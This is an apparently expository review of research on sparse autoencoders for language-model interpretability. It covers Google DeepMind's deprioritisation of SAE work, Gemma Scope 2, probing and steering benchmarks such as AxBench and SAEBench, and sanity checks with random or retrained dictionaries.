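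### What the team deprioritised

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment and exploring other directions". By fundamental research they meant work aimed at understanding and improving SAEs. They said they would keep SAEs as one of their tools, did not consider them useless and were not committing to give up on them. They added that they might return to the research if they found an especially promising direction or if others made significant progress on the main problems.

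Smith and colleagues called the harmful-intent experiment disheartening, but not enough on its own to justify a change of direction. They also considered poor results that other teams had reported at around the same time, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues on probing and the AxBench benchmark on steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. SAEs had also done badly at unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a model. Their clear successes against simpler methods were mostly in narrow or artificial settings. The team thought good uses shouldn't be so hard to find if SAEs were really a big step forward.

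The team also pointed to flaws in the latents themselves. Weak activations often seemed to have no clear meaning, latents failed to fire on some of the text they were supposed to detect, and more specific latents absorbed general ones. The team doubted that researchers could fix all of these flaws, or that a single correct set of concepts even exists. But it conceded that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell apart from fixable ones.

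In the discussion with Marks, Neel Nanda, the team's leader, also said that many pieces of evidence together had changed his mind. He said his colleagues disagreed about how much weight to give the harmful-intent experiment. He would have accepted a slightly lower score from the SAEs, but to him a large gap suggested either that they had missed the right concepts or that harmful intent wasn't one of the model's concepts.

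The decision was therefore partly about how to divide limited effort. Smith and colleagues argued that the field's large investment in SAEs had made most sense when they seemed likely to transform the rest of interpretability. They no longer expected that from SAEs or related methods such as transcoders, and speculated that the field was investing somewhat too much in them. They chose to study three topics next: models that reason at length before answering, models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and the differences between models.

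They still encouraged other people to work on SAEs, but wanted less effort spent on slightly lowering error at the same sparsity and more on finding and fixing what goes wrong in practical tasks. They also thought it worthwhile to greatly reduce the compute SAEs need, even if quality fell somewhat. They were encouraged by a recent design, the Matryoshka SAE, which contains a series of nested dictionaries, each trained to reconstruct the activation by itself. Because the smallest dictionary has only a few latents, it has to learn general concepts, which reduces absorption.

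### Gemma Scope 2 and later work

In December 2025 the same team released Gemma Scope 2, its collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that fundamental research on SAEs was a low priority but said it hoped the collection would be useful to others. The project was large despite that low priority. According to a statement quoted in Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*, it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total.

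The new collection incorporates several lessons from the March study. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on each base model, then fine-tuned them on conversations with answers written by the corresponding chat model. They used Matryoshka training throughout. They also trained transcoders that work across several layers, but only for the two smallest models. The widest SAEs are no wider than the widest in the first Gemma Scope.

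Another change deals with latents that fire on a large share of tokens and are often hard to interpret. The usual penalty on L0 doesn't specifically discourage them, because ten latents that each fire on 5% of tokens add 0.5 to L0, the same as one latent that fires on 50%. In the March study, the team added a penalty based on the square of each latent's firing frequency. This penalty is ten times as large for the single latent as for the other ten combined. It removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction slightly worse. With a similar penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

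Penalizing frequent latents may not make the dictionaries better. Smith and colleagues warned that these latents might represent something real, or that the penalty might just split an unreadable latent into several equally unreadable ones that fire less often. The first concern is more serious because Gemma 2 relies heavily on the dense channel that Deng and colleagues tested.

Frequent latents can also make the usual measure of a dictionary's interpretability misleading, because it gives every latent equal weight. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most latents respond only to specific pairs of words, while the few others fire constantly and do all the reconstruction. If 95,000 of 100,000 latents were interpretable word-pair latents, the dictionary would score very well, but almost all the latents active on a typical token would be uninterpretable. The team therefore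 recommends also reporting a score that weights each latent by how often it fires.

McDougall and colleagues evaluated the new dictionaries mainly on reconstruction, the splice test, firing frequency and how well a language model could describe the latents. These results don't show whether Matryoshka training narrowed the gap with linear probes on harmful requests. The team left such comparisons to others and included tests against simple baselines in its list of open problems. It said it was interested in using SAEs to trace computations and debug strange behaviour, but less excited about inventing new designs.

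The team's later statements are consistent with this. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, describes SAEs as powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but recommends building a labelled dataset once researchers know what they want to study. It also acknowledges a counterexample in which SAEs seemed to make better classifiers for personal information, although they did worse when the data was only in English. *GDM Interp Progress Updates* lists five further posts from mid-2026, on topics such as how models behave when they know they are being tested and how training gives Gemini its safety properties. None of the posts' titles mentions SAEs, although some of the projects may still have used them.

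## Tests across many tasks: probing, steering and SAEBench

The harmful-intent study used a single task, and the linear probe made almost no errors on it, so an SAE had little room to improve. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with linear probes on 113 tasks, including many they expected to be difficult. Other teams built benchmarks for steering and for the quality of the latents themselves. SAEs mostly did worse than simple supervised methods on these tests, but part of the gap came from how researchers picked the latents.

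### 113 tasks and a practitioner's choice

Each of the 113 tasks is a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The team ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and recorded the layer 20 activation at the last token. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on these activations, including small neural networks and logistic regression, a standard linear probe. For the SAE probes, they found the latents whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" texts, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression to those.

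Anyone who trains enough SAE probes will find one that beats the baseline on the test data by chance. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used what they call the "quiver of arrows" approach. They imagined a practitioner who trains several probes on a task and keeps the one with the best validation score. They then measured how well the chosen probe did on the test data, with and without SAE probes among the options.

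Adding SAE probes to the options can lower test performance when the practitioner chooses a probe by its validation score. Suppose the best ordinary probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner picks the SAE probe and gets a test AUROC 0.02 lower than the ordinary probe's. SAE probes therefore help only if their advantage on the validation data carries over to new texts.

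With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. This didn't surprise the team, because an SAE discards some of the activation and a linear probe already works well with enough data. They expected SAEs to be more useful when a good linear probe is hard to learn, and tested four such conditions.

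| Condition | What the team changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best choice with and without SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Best choice with and without SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test texts altered on eight tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

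In the last two conditions, a practitioner couldn't use the validation data to choose a method because it no longer resembled the test data, so the methods had to be compared directly.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise. In some of these settings the practitioner would have picked them on as many as 40 tasks, so they often did well on validation data without doing better on test data. Under covariate shift, where the team translated some texts and changed the names in others, the SAE probe often generalised worse than logistic regression.

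One of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room" in a text, shows how this can happen. One latent detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC on French translations was only 0.64. The team translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. Its published description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English text but too broad.

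The team also tested whether SAE probes failed because they relied on irrelevant latents. They had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then removed the least relevant. On two tasks this raised the AUROC on shifted texts by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it. So irrelevant latents caused some of the drop, but the relevant latents also failed to generalize to the shifted texts.

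One unlucky dataset probably doesn't explain these results. They do, however, depend on the particular SAEs tested and on a selection rule that ranks each latent separately, so it may miss latents that work well in combination. Within the Gemma Scope collection, dictionary width made little difference to probe performance, while a higher L0, meaning less sparsity, improved it. This is some evidence against the idea that sparsity itself makes latents good inputs to a classifier.

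### Early gains that stronger baselines removed

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. They used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only its value at the last token. When Kantamneni's team tried using the highest value on a subset of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

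But the ordinary probes in this comparison still used only the last token. The team therefore trained a probe that learns both which tokens to attend to and what to detect in them. Taking the highest value of each activation entry across tokens would have been a poor remedy, because a single entry usually has no meaning of its own. Once the comparison included this attention probe, the SAE probes' win rate dropped to 8.7%.

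The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper describes a sample of 60. Either way, the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is only a few tasks. Its direction is still informative, because more than half of the apparent gain came from giving one method more of the text. Kantamneni and colleagues point out the same weakness in a 2025 study by Gallifant and others, who found that SAE probes did better on safety-related data but compared them only with single-token baselines.

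Finding errors in datasets looked like another advantage. CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, contains many doubtful labels. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences it fired on despite a "grammatical" label were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models classified 1,000 CoLA sentences, their majority answer differed from the label for a quarter of them. In the original study of CoLA, native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels.

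Logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences. But on the sentences where the vote contradicted the labels, the single latent was considerably more accurate, probably because logistic regression had learned some of the labelling mistakes, while the latent was trained without labels. The two were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the latent must have been worse on those with correct labels.

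This suggests that SAE latents may be useful when labels contain systematic mistakes, which the label-noise test could have missed. Random flips mostly cancel out with enough data because they don't pull a probe in a consistent direction. Systematic mistakes do, so a probe can learn them, but a latent trained without the labels can't. However, one dataset is weak evidence for a general advantage, particularly as language models supplied the corrected labels.

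Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether SAEs had become better at probing over time. They tested eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, all with about 16,000 latents and trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. With only one score per design, the test could have missed a modest improvement. Several of these designs had clearly improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, but the results rule out an obvious improvement in probing.

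### AxBench: detecting and steering 500 concepts

A classifier only has to read a concept from an activation, while steering also requires a direction that changes what the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers in each.

For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE latents with descriptions written by language models. GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing each concept. The supervised methods learned from 144 labelled texts per concept. The detection test included deliberately difficult texts that used a related word in a different sense.

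The team tested steering by asking the model to follow ordinary instructions while they pushed its activations towards a concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

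| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not applicable | 0.615 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest supervised methods, takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights in the model.

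SAEs did worse at detection mostly because their latents were chosen by description. When the team instead used the labelled texts to pick the latent that best separated them, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap to difference in means. The dictionary usually had a latent that could detect the concept, but its description often wasn't the one that matched. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

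The high detection scores are also weak evidence of what the model represents, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Texts that a language model writes on request tend to contain telltale words. The benchmark is therefore better at identifying a badly chosen latent than at distinguishing between good ways of reading activations.

However, choosing a latent with labelled texts didn't improve steering. The SAEs averaged only 0.165 on a scale up to 2, which is about the average that one perfect answer in every twelve would produce if the other eleven scored 0. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, was even worse at steering than the SAEs, so a direction that reveals whether a concept is present doesn't necessarily make the model write about it.

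### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) use this distinction in their reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They argue that researchers had been choosing latents by the texts that activate them, when steering depends on how the latents affect the model's output. A latent's effect often differs from what its activating texts suggest. One latent in an early layer fired on the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text. A latent in a later layer promoted the word "hair" without firing on it, and amplifying it moderately produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

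The team measures this second property with an output score. They project the latent's direction onto the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it should promote. They then amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and measure how far the highest-ranked of these tokens rises in probability and rank. This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled examples. Output scores were near zero for latents in early layers and much higher for those in the last third of the layers.

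On AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B, discarding latents with low output scores raised the steering score considerably.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues measured it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues measured it, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
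| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With the filter, SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 and came fairly close to it at layer 20, but they closed only 35 to 40% of the original gap to prompting. Comparing the first and third rows also overstates the filter's effect. At layer 31, three-quarters of the gain was present before Arad and colleagues applied the filter, so that part must come from some other difference between the two experiments. The strength of the push may be one cause. Arad and colleagues scaled it to the most active latent on the prompt, whereas Wu and colleagues scaled it to the highest value recorded for the latent being steered.

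Another problem with the comparison is that the filtered SAEs seem to have been scored on fewer concepts than the 500 used for the other methods. Each AxBench concept came from the description of one latent, so discarding a latent would discard its concept too. The result is good evidence that some latents steer well and that researchers can identify them with little compute. But someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that its latent has a low output score.

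*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) replaced the descriptions as well. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts by topic. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the latent fired predicted the tag. They removed latents with low output scores, kept the 50 best pairs and chose a separate steering strength for each. SAEs then scored close to LoRA on AxBench's scale but still below prompting.

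This is the more favourable result for SAEs, but they lose part of their advantage because choosing latents now requires labelled posts. The selection also favours concepts for which the dictionary has an unusually good latent. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores does not give the best steering. Latents that point in nearly the same direction as a linear probe tended to steer about equally well, which suggests that the dictionary had split one concept among several latents.

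Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting is a demanding baseline because developers train chat models to follow instructions. It is the right comparison for someone who just wants text about baseball, but it matters less to a researcher who changes a latent to test whether the model uses it, since a prompt can't isolate one direction inside the model.

### SAEBench and the problem with sparsity

If better reconstruction doesn't reliably lead to better probes, designers need another target. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled eight measures and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents each. They focused on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

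Two of the measures were already standard: the splice test and a score for how well a language model can describe the latents. Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to classify a text, and another measure looks for absorption. The other four test whether researchers can change one thing without disturbing others. RAVEL checks whether swapping latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving the local language as French. The unlearning test checks whether researchers can remove knowledge of biology without damaging knowledge of other subjects. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting latents stops a profession classifier from relying on gender, and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether deleting the latents for one class leaves the other classes intact.

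The designs that reconstructed activations best at a given L0 often did not score best on the other measures. ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, did worst on the splice test but were the best at classifying texts from a single latent when more than 200 latents were active. Wider dictionaries preserved the model's predictions better and had latents that were easier to describe, but for most designs they also had more absorption and lower SCR scores.

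Absorption can improve the usual trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity while making a latent less reliable. Suppose that any mammal adds (1, 0) to the activation and a pig also adds (0, 1), so a text about a pig gives (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent for each direction needs both to reconstruct the pig text. If the second latent points along (1, 1) instead, it can reconstruct the pig text by itself, and the first can stay inactive. The error is still zero and L0 is lower, but the mammal latent is now active only for mammals other than pigs, so a probe that relies on it will miss the pigs.

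A Matryoshka SAE discourages this by adding up the errors of several nested dictionaries. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the mammal latent. On the pig text, this dictionary's squared error is 1 if the latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. The full dictionary can reconstruct the text exactly either way, so the total error is also 1 if the mammal latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. The lower error favors a mammal latent that still fires on pigs, even though this takes an extra active latent.

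The results on Gemma matched this reasoning. With fewer than 100 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs on preserving the model's predictions. But with 40 to 200 active latents, they were best on five of the eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. On the measures of separating concepts, their advantage grew with width, while most other designs got worse. With more than 200 active latents they often had no lead, and their advantage on SCR didn't appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model.

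Researchers made this progress on a specific fault by accepting slightly worse reconstruction, so it would have looked like a small step backwards on a curve of FVU against width. It also complicates the negative result on newer designs, because Kantamneni and colleagues included a Matryoshka SAE from the same collection among the eight they tested. They used narrower dictionaries and combined 16 latents, which probably hid some of the difference. If a general latent misses the pigs, a probe that can use 15 others can often add the pig latent.

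### How much of a lead is noise

SAEBench's scores are uncertain, and two of the five measures that favoured Matryoshka SAEs have since been seriously questioned. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's tests, which he had helped to build. He ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how much two SAEs' scores must differ for a single run of each to distinguish them.

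| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 tasks, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, overall separation | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents deleted, an SAE would have to score nearly twice the average for the difference to mean much. Kantamneni and colleagues' 113-task version of sparse probing was the most reliable measure overall.

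Because a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions and compared their benchmark scores with how well they had recovered those directions. Sparse probing scores generally tracked recovery. When he deleted ten latents, TPP scores did not correlate with recovery and SCR scores correlated positively. When he deleted 50 or more, the SCR correlation was negative, so better dictionaries tended to score lower. Even with ten deleted, a perfect dictionary made from the true directions scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

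On Gemma 2 2B, SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents deleted also fell as training went on, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both metrics. Karvonen and colleagues mainly reported results for 20 deleted latents, which is between the setting where SCR seemed to work and the one where it had reversed. The SCR and TPP results are therefore weak evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. The lead that Matryoshka SAEs have on RAVEL is better supported, and the audit didn't cover absorption, the problem they were designed to fix.

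Smaller design choices are harder still to judge. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores could confidently distinguish the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. A team that trained each variant with only one seed could easily adopt a change that did nothing, and later work would build on it.

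The audit weakens one argument that SAE research has stalled. If most benchmarks are too noisy to detect small improvements, flat scores are weak evidence that there were none. But the same noise means that many claimed improvements are also unproven. The audit casts less doubt on the comparison with linear probes, because the 113-task test was the least noisy and SAE probes had no advantage there.

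### Known concepts and coverage

An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. A probe on the latents can beat one on the activation only if the latents make that information easier to use, such as by filtering out interference or letting the probe learn from fewer examples. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Even a complete dictionary could therefore lose to a linear probe on the activation, so a loss counts against using an SAE as a classifier but doesn't prove that its dictionary is incomplete.

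A mediocre SAE can also score well on sparse probing. In Chanin's artificial data, probes that used 16 latents detected single directions with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE. Yet the average similarity between the SAEs' latents and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. Once an SAE is good enough for the classifier, further improvement barely changes its sparse probing score.

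Comparing a probe on one latent with a probe on all of them is more informative. If the single-latent probe does badly but the full probe does well, the dictionary contains the information but hasn't isolated the concept in one latent. If the full probe does badly, some of the information is missing or in a form that the probe can't use.

*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) made this comparison in a model that predicts protein shapes. Accuracy here is the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. For strands, one of the basic shapes within a protein, a supervised probe on the raw activations scored 0.82 and the best single latent scored 0.51. But probes on all the latents together kept about 97% of the supervised probes' performance in the main part of the model, though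 only about 82% in the later part, which generates the final structure.

In the main part, then, SAEs fall short mostly because they don't give each concept its own latent, while the later part shows a more serious loss. These percentages come from a protein model, so they don't carry over to a language model like Gemma. Results for image models are similar to those for text, at least for simple classifiers. In *SwordBench* (2026), SAE-based classifiers consistently did worse than linear probes on ISIC medical images.

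The 113 tasks and AxBench's 500 concepts per layer are a tiny sample of what a dictionary with a million latents might contain. AxBench also took its concepts from descriptions of SAE latents, so it couldn't reveal a concept that had no latent. Without a list of the model's own features, these scores are only indirect evidence of how many of those features SAEs capture.

The protein work also illustrates the advantage of training without labels. A companion study found latents for functional patterns missing from SwissProt, a standard protein database, including one around a histidine involved in the chemistry of certain enzymes. Reading the passages that a linear probe scores highest can also reveal an unexpected pattern. But Kantamneni and colleagues note that this exposes only the most relevant pattern, whereas an SAE can separate several of differing importance. A fair comparison on discovery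 would give teams using each method a model or dataset with a flaw unknown to them and see which team finds it.

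## Random dictionaries and repeated training: what good scores fail to show

SAEs should be compared with weak baselines as well as strong ones such as linear probes and prompting, because a benchmark score means little if a dictionary that has learned almost nothing would score nearly as well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built such dictionaries by holding parts of an SAE at random values during training. Other teams trained the same SAE repeatedly from different random starting points to check whether it learned the same latents each time. These tests exposed faults that ordinary scores hide, though some are faults in the scores themselves and others are fairly simple to fix.

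### Artificial data with known features

Researchers need artificial data to count how many of the true features an SAE has found. Korznikov and colleagues used the same kind of data as the artificial test described earlier, making each activation by adding about 20 of the 3,200 random directions. They trained four kinds of SAE with one latent per direction and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

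In the simpler version of the test, each feature was present in one out of 160 activations. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. For BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active latents over a batch of tokens instead of on each token, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The team thinks TopK did better because its stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

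In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000. The results followed the same pattern as in the earlier test. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

Some features appear far more often than others, which helps explain how an autoencoder can recover few features and still explain much of the variance. A feature's share of the variance is roughly proportional to how often it appears. The most common 9% of these features account for about 59% of all appearances, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. TopK therefore recovered nearly all the features that matter for reconstruction, and about five times as many features overall as the others, but its explained variance was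 no higher.

The team also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, whose artificial features have more structure, including hierarchies and correlations. Explained variance was a better guide there. Similarity here is the average cosine between each true direction and the nearest latent.

| Design | Variance explained, L0 = 20 | Similarity, L0 = 20 | Variance explained, L0 = 100 | Similarity, L0 = 100 |
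|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Designs that explained more variance also had latents closer to the true directions, except in one near-tie. Explained variance can therefore help rank designs trained on the same data, but it can't show that a dictionary is right, since a score of 0.89 came with a similarity to the true directions of only about 0.5.

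Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's advantage carries over to real language models. On Gemma 2 2B, partly random TopK dictionaries scored nearly as well as the trained one on standard measures, and the same was true of other designs. But the team also argues that these measures can't establish whether a dictionary has found the true features. If so, the scores can't show that TopK failed to find them.

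### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained three handicapped versions for comparison with ordinary SAEs:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. The encoder learns as usual.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move, as long as it keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder again learns as usual.
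- The *frozen encoder* keeps random encoder weights and learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The main comparison used BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing columns give accuracy on yes-or-no tasks, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing score is RAVEL, from SAEBench.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
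|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Interpretability scores were even closer. In samples of 200 latents, a language model's descriptions predicted when the latents fired with an accuracy of 0.90 for the trained dictionary and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

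The team's conclusion that the random baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Its headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, which was the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing. No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every measure. Across two designs and three layers, including one in Llama 3 8B, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each average came from only three training runs, so the tests could easily have missed other real differences.

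The gaps are still small. With one latent, the frozen decoder kept 87% of the trained dictionary's improvement over guessing. Someone who saw only its score of 0.69 might reasonably conclude that its latents pointed along real features.

The editing scores should be measured from about 0.5 rather than 0, because RAVEL averages a score for changing the intended fact and a score for leaving the other facts alone. An edit that changed nothing would get about 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Consistent with this, one random dictionary for Llama scored 0.485 for editing even though it explained none of the variance and classified texts no better than chance. The trained SAEs on that layer scored only about 0.53. Every dictionary for layer 19 of Gemma also scored close to 0.5, so a match between random and trained dictionaries there shows only that neither could edit much. In layer 12, which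 is more informative, the frozen decoder achieved about a quarter of the trained dictionary's improvement over 0.5, and the soft-frozen decoder achieved all of it.

The baselines also freeze different parts of the autoencoder. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when latents fire, which the encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen. High scores for the frozen-decoder baseline may therefore reflect real learning about the text. They show that a latent can detect a concept well while adding a nearly arbitrary direction to the reconstruction, which is a problem for anyone who wants to steer with that direction. The frozen encoder is the better control for whether latents have learned what to detect, and it scored worse on both measures.

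### What a soft-frozen direction can still learn

The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful baseline, so it matters how random it really is. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and t some target direction at right angles to it, each of length 1. The latent may move to

u = 0.8r + 0.6t

This vector also has length 1, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with r is 0.8, which the rule allows, and its cosine with t is 0.6.

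Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space are typically almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.02, so almost any latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target. Among 73,728 random starting directions, the one nearest to a given target would have a cosine of roughly 0.09 with it, and could reach about 0.67.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any latent can point exactly along a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This is correct for exact alignment but doesn't rule out partial alignment, and a cosine of 0.6 is about 30 times what chance usually gives. The soft-frozen decoder is better described as a dictionary that learned under a constraint.

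The team's experiment with tighter constraints fits this description. Every run in the table below started from directions drawn uniformly from the sphere. This is why the frozen decoder explains less variance here than in the table above, where its random directions had the same covariance as real activations.

| Minimum cosine with random start | Highest cosine with a target at right angles | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Editing |
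|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No constraint | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Letting the directions change even slightly, as in the second row, closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance between frozen and trained directions. Editing also improves as the directions are allowed to change more, until it matches the trained dictionary. The experiment therefore shows that good editing needs only partly aligned directions, but not that random ones are enough. Single-latent probing scores show no such trend among the constrained dictionaries, which is expected because these scores depend on the encoder.

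Korznikov's team based the limit of 0.8 on results from ordinary training. After 10% of its training, a JumpReLU dictionary already explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while its directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their random starting directions. Most of the reconstruction score therefore comes before the directions have moved very far.

If latents stayed that close to their random starting points, each training run would produce different latents. Suppose two runs each have a latent with a cosine of 0.6 to the same feature, and the rest of each latent is left over from a different random start. The cosine between these latents would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and a researcher comparing the dictionaries would probably not recognise them as the same latent.

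### How many latents come back

Retraining SAEs from a new random start directly tests whether they find one particular set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the same model, data and data order. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to maximize overall similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

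Only about 30% of latents were shared across training runs for TopK dictionaries with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B. The share was 42% for dictionaries with 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were readable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its behaviour well, but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other run was only 0.10. A researcher who trains one dictionary can therefore miss readable latents that would appear in another run.

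Longer training increased the overlap, while wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. The effect of width counts against convergence, which requires latents to reappear as dictionaries grow. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

The 30% figure may overstate the disagreement, because two dictionaries can describe the same region of activation space with different latents. On the circle of weekdays, for example, one run might place four latents at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and another at 45, 135, 225 and 315. The nearest latents would then be 45 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.71, which barely passes the test. If each run had three evenly spaced latents, the nearest could be 60 degrees apart and fail the test, even though both runs had found the same plane.

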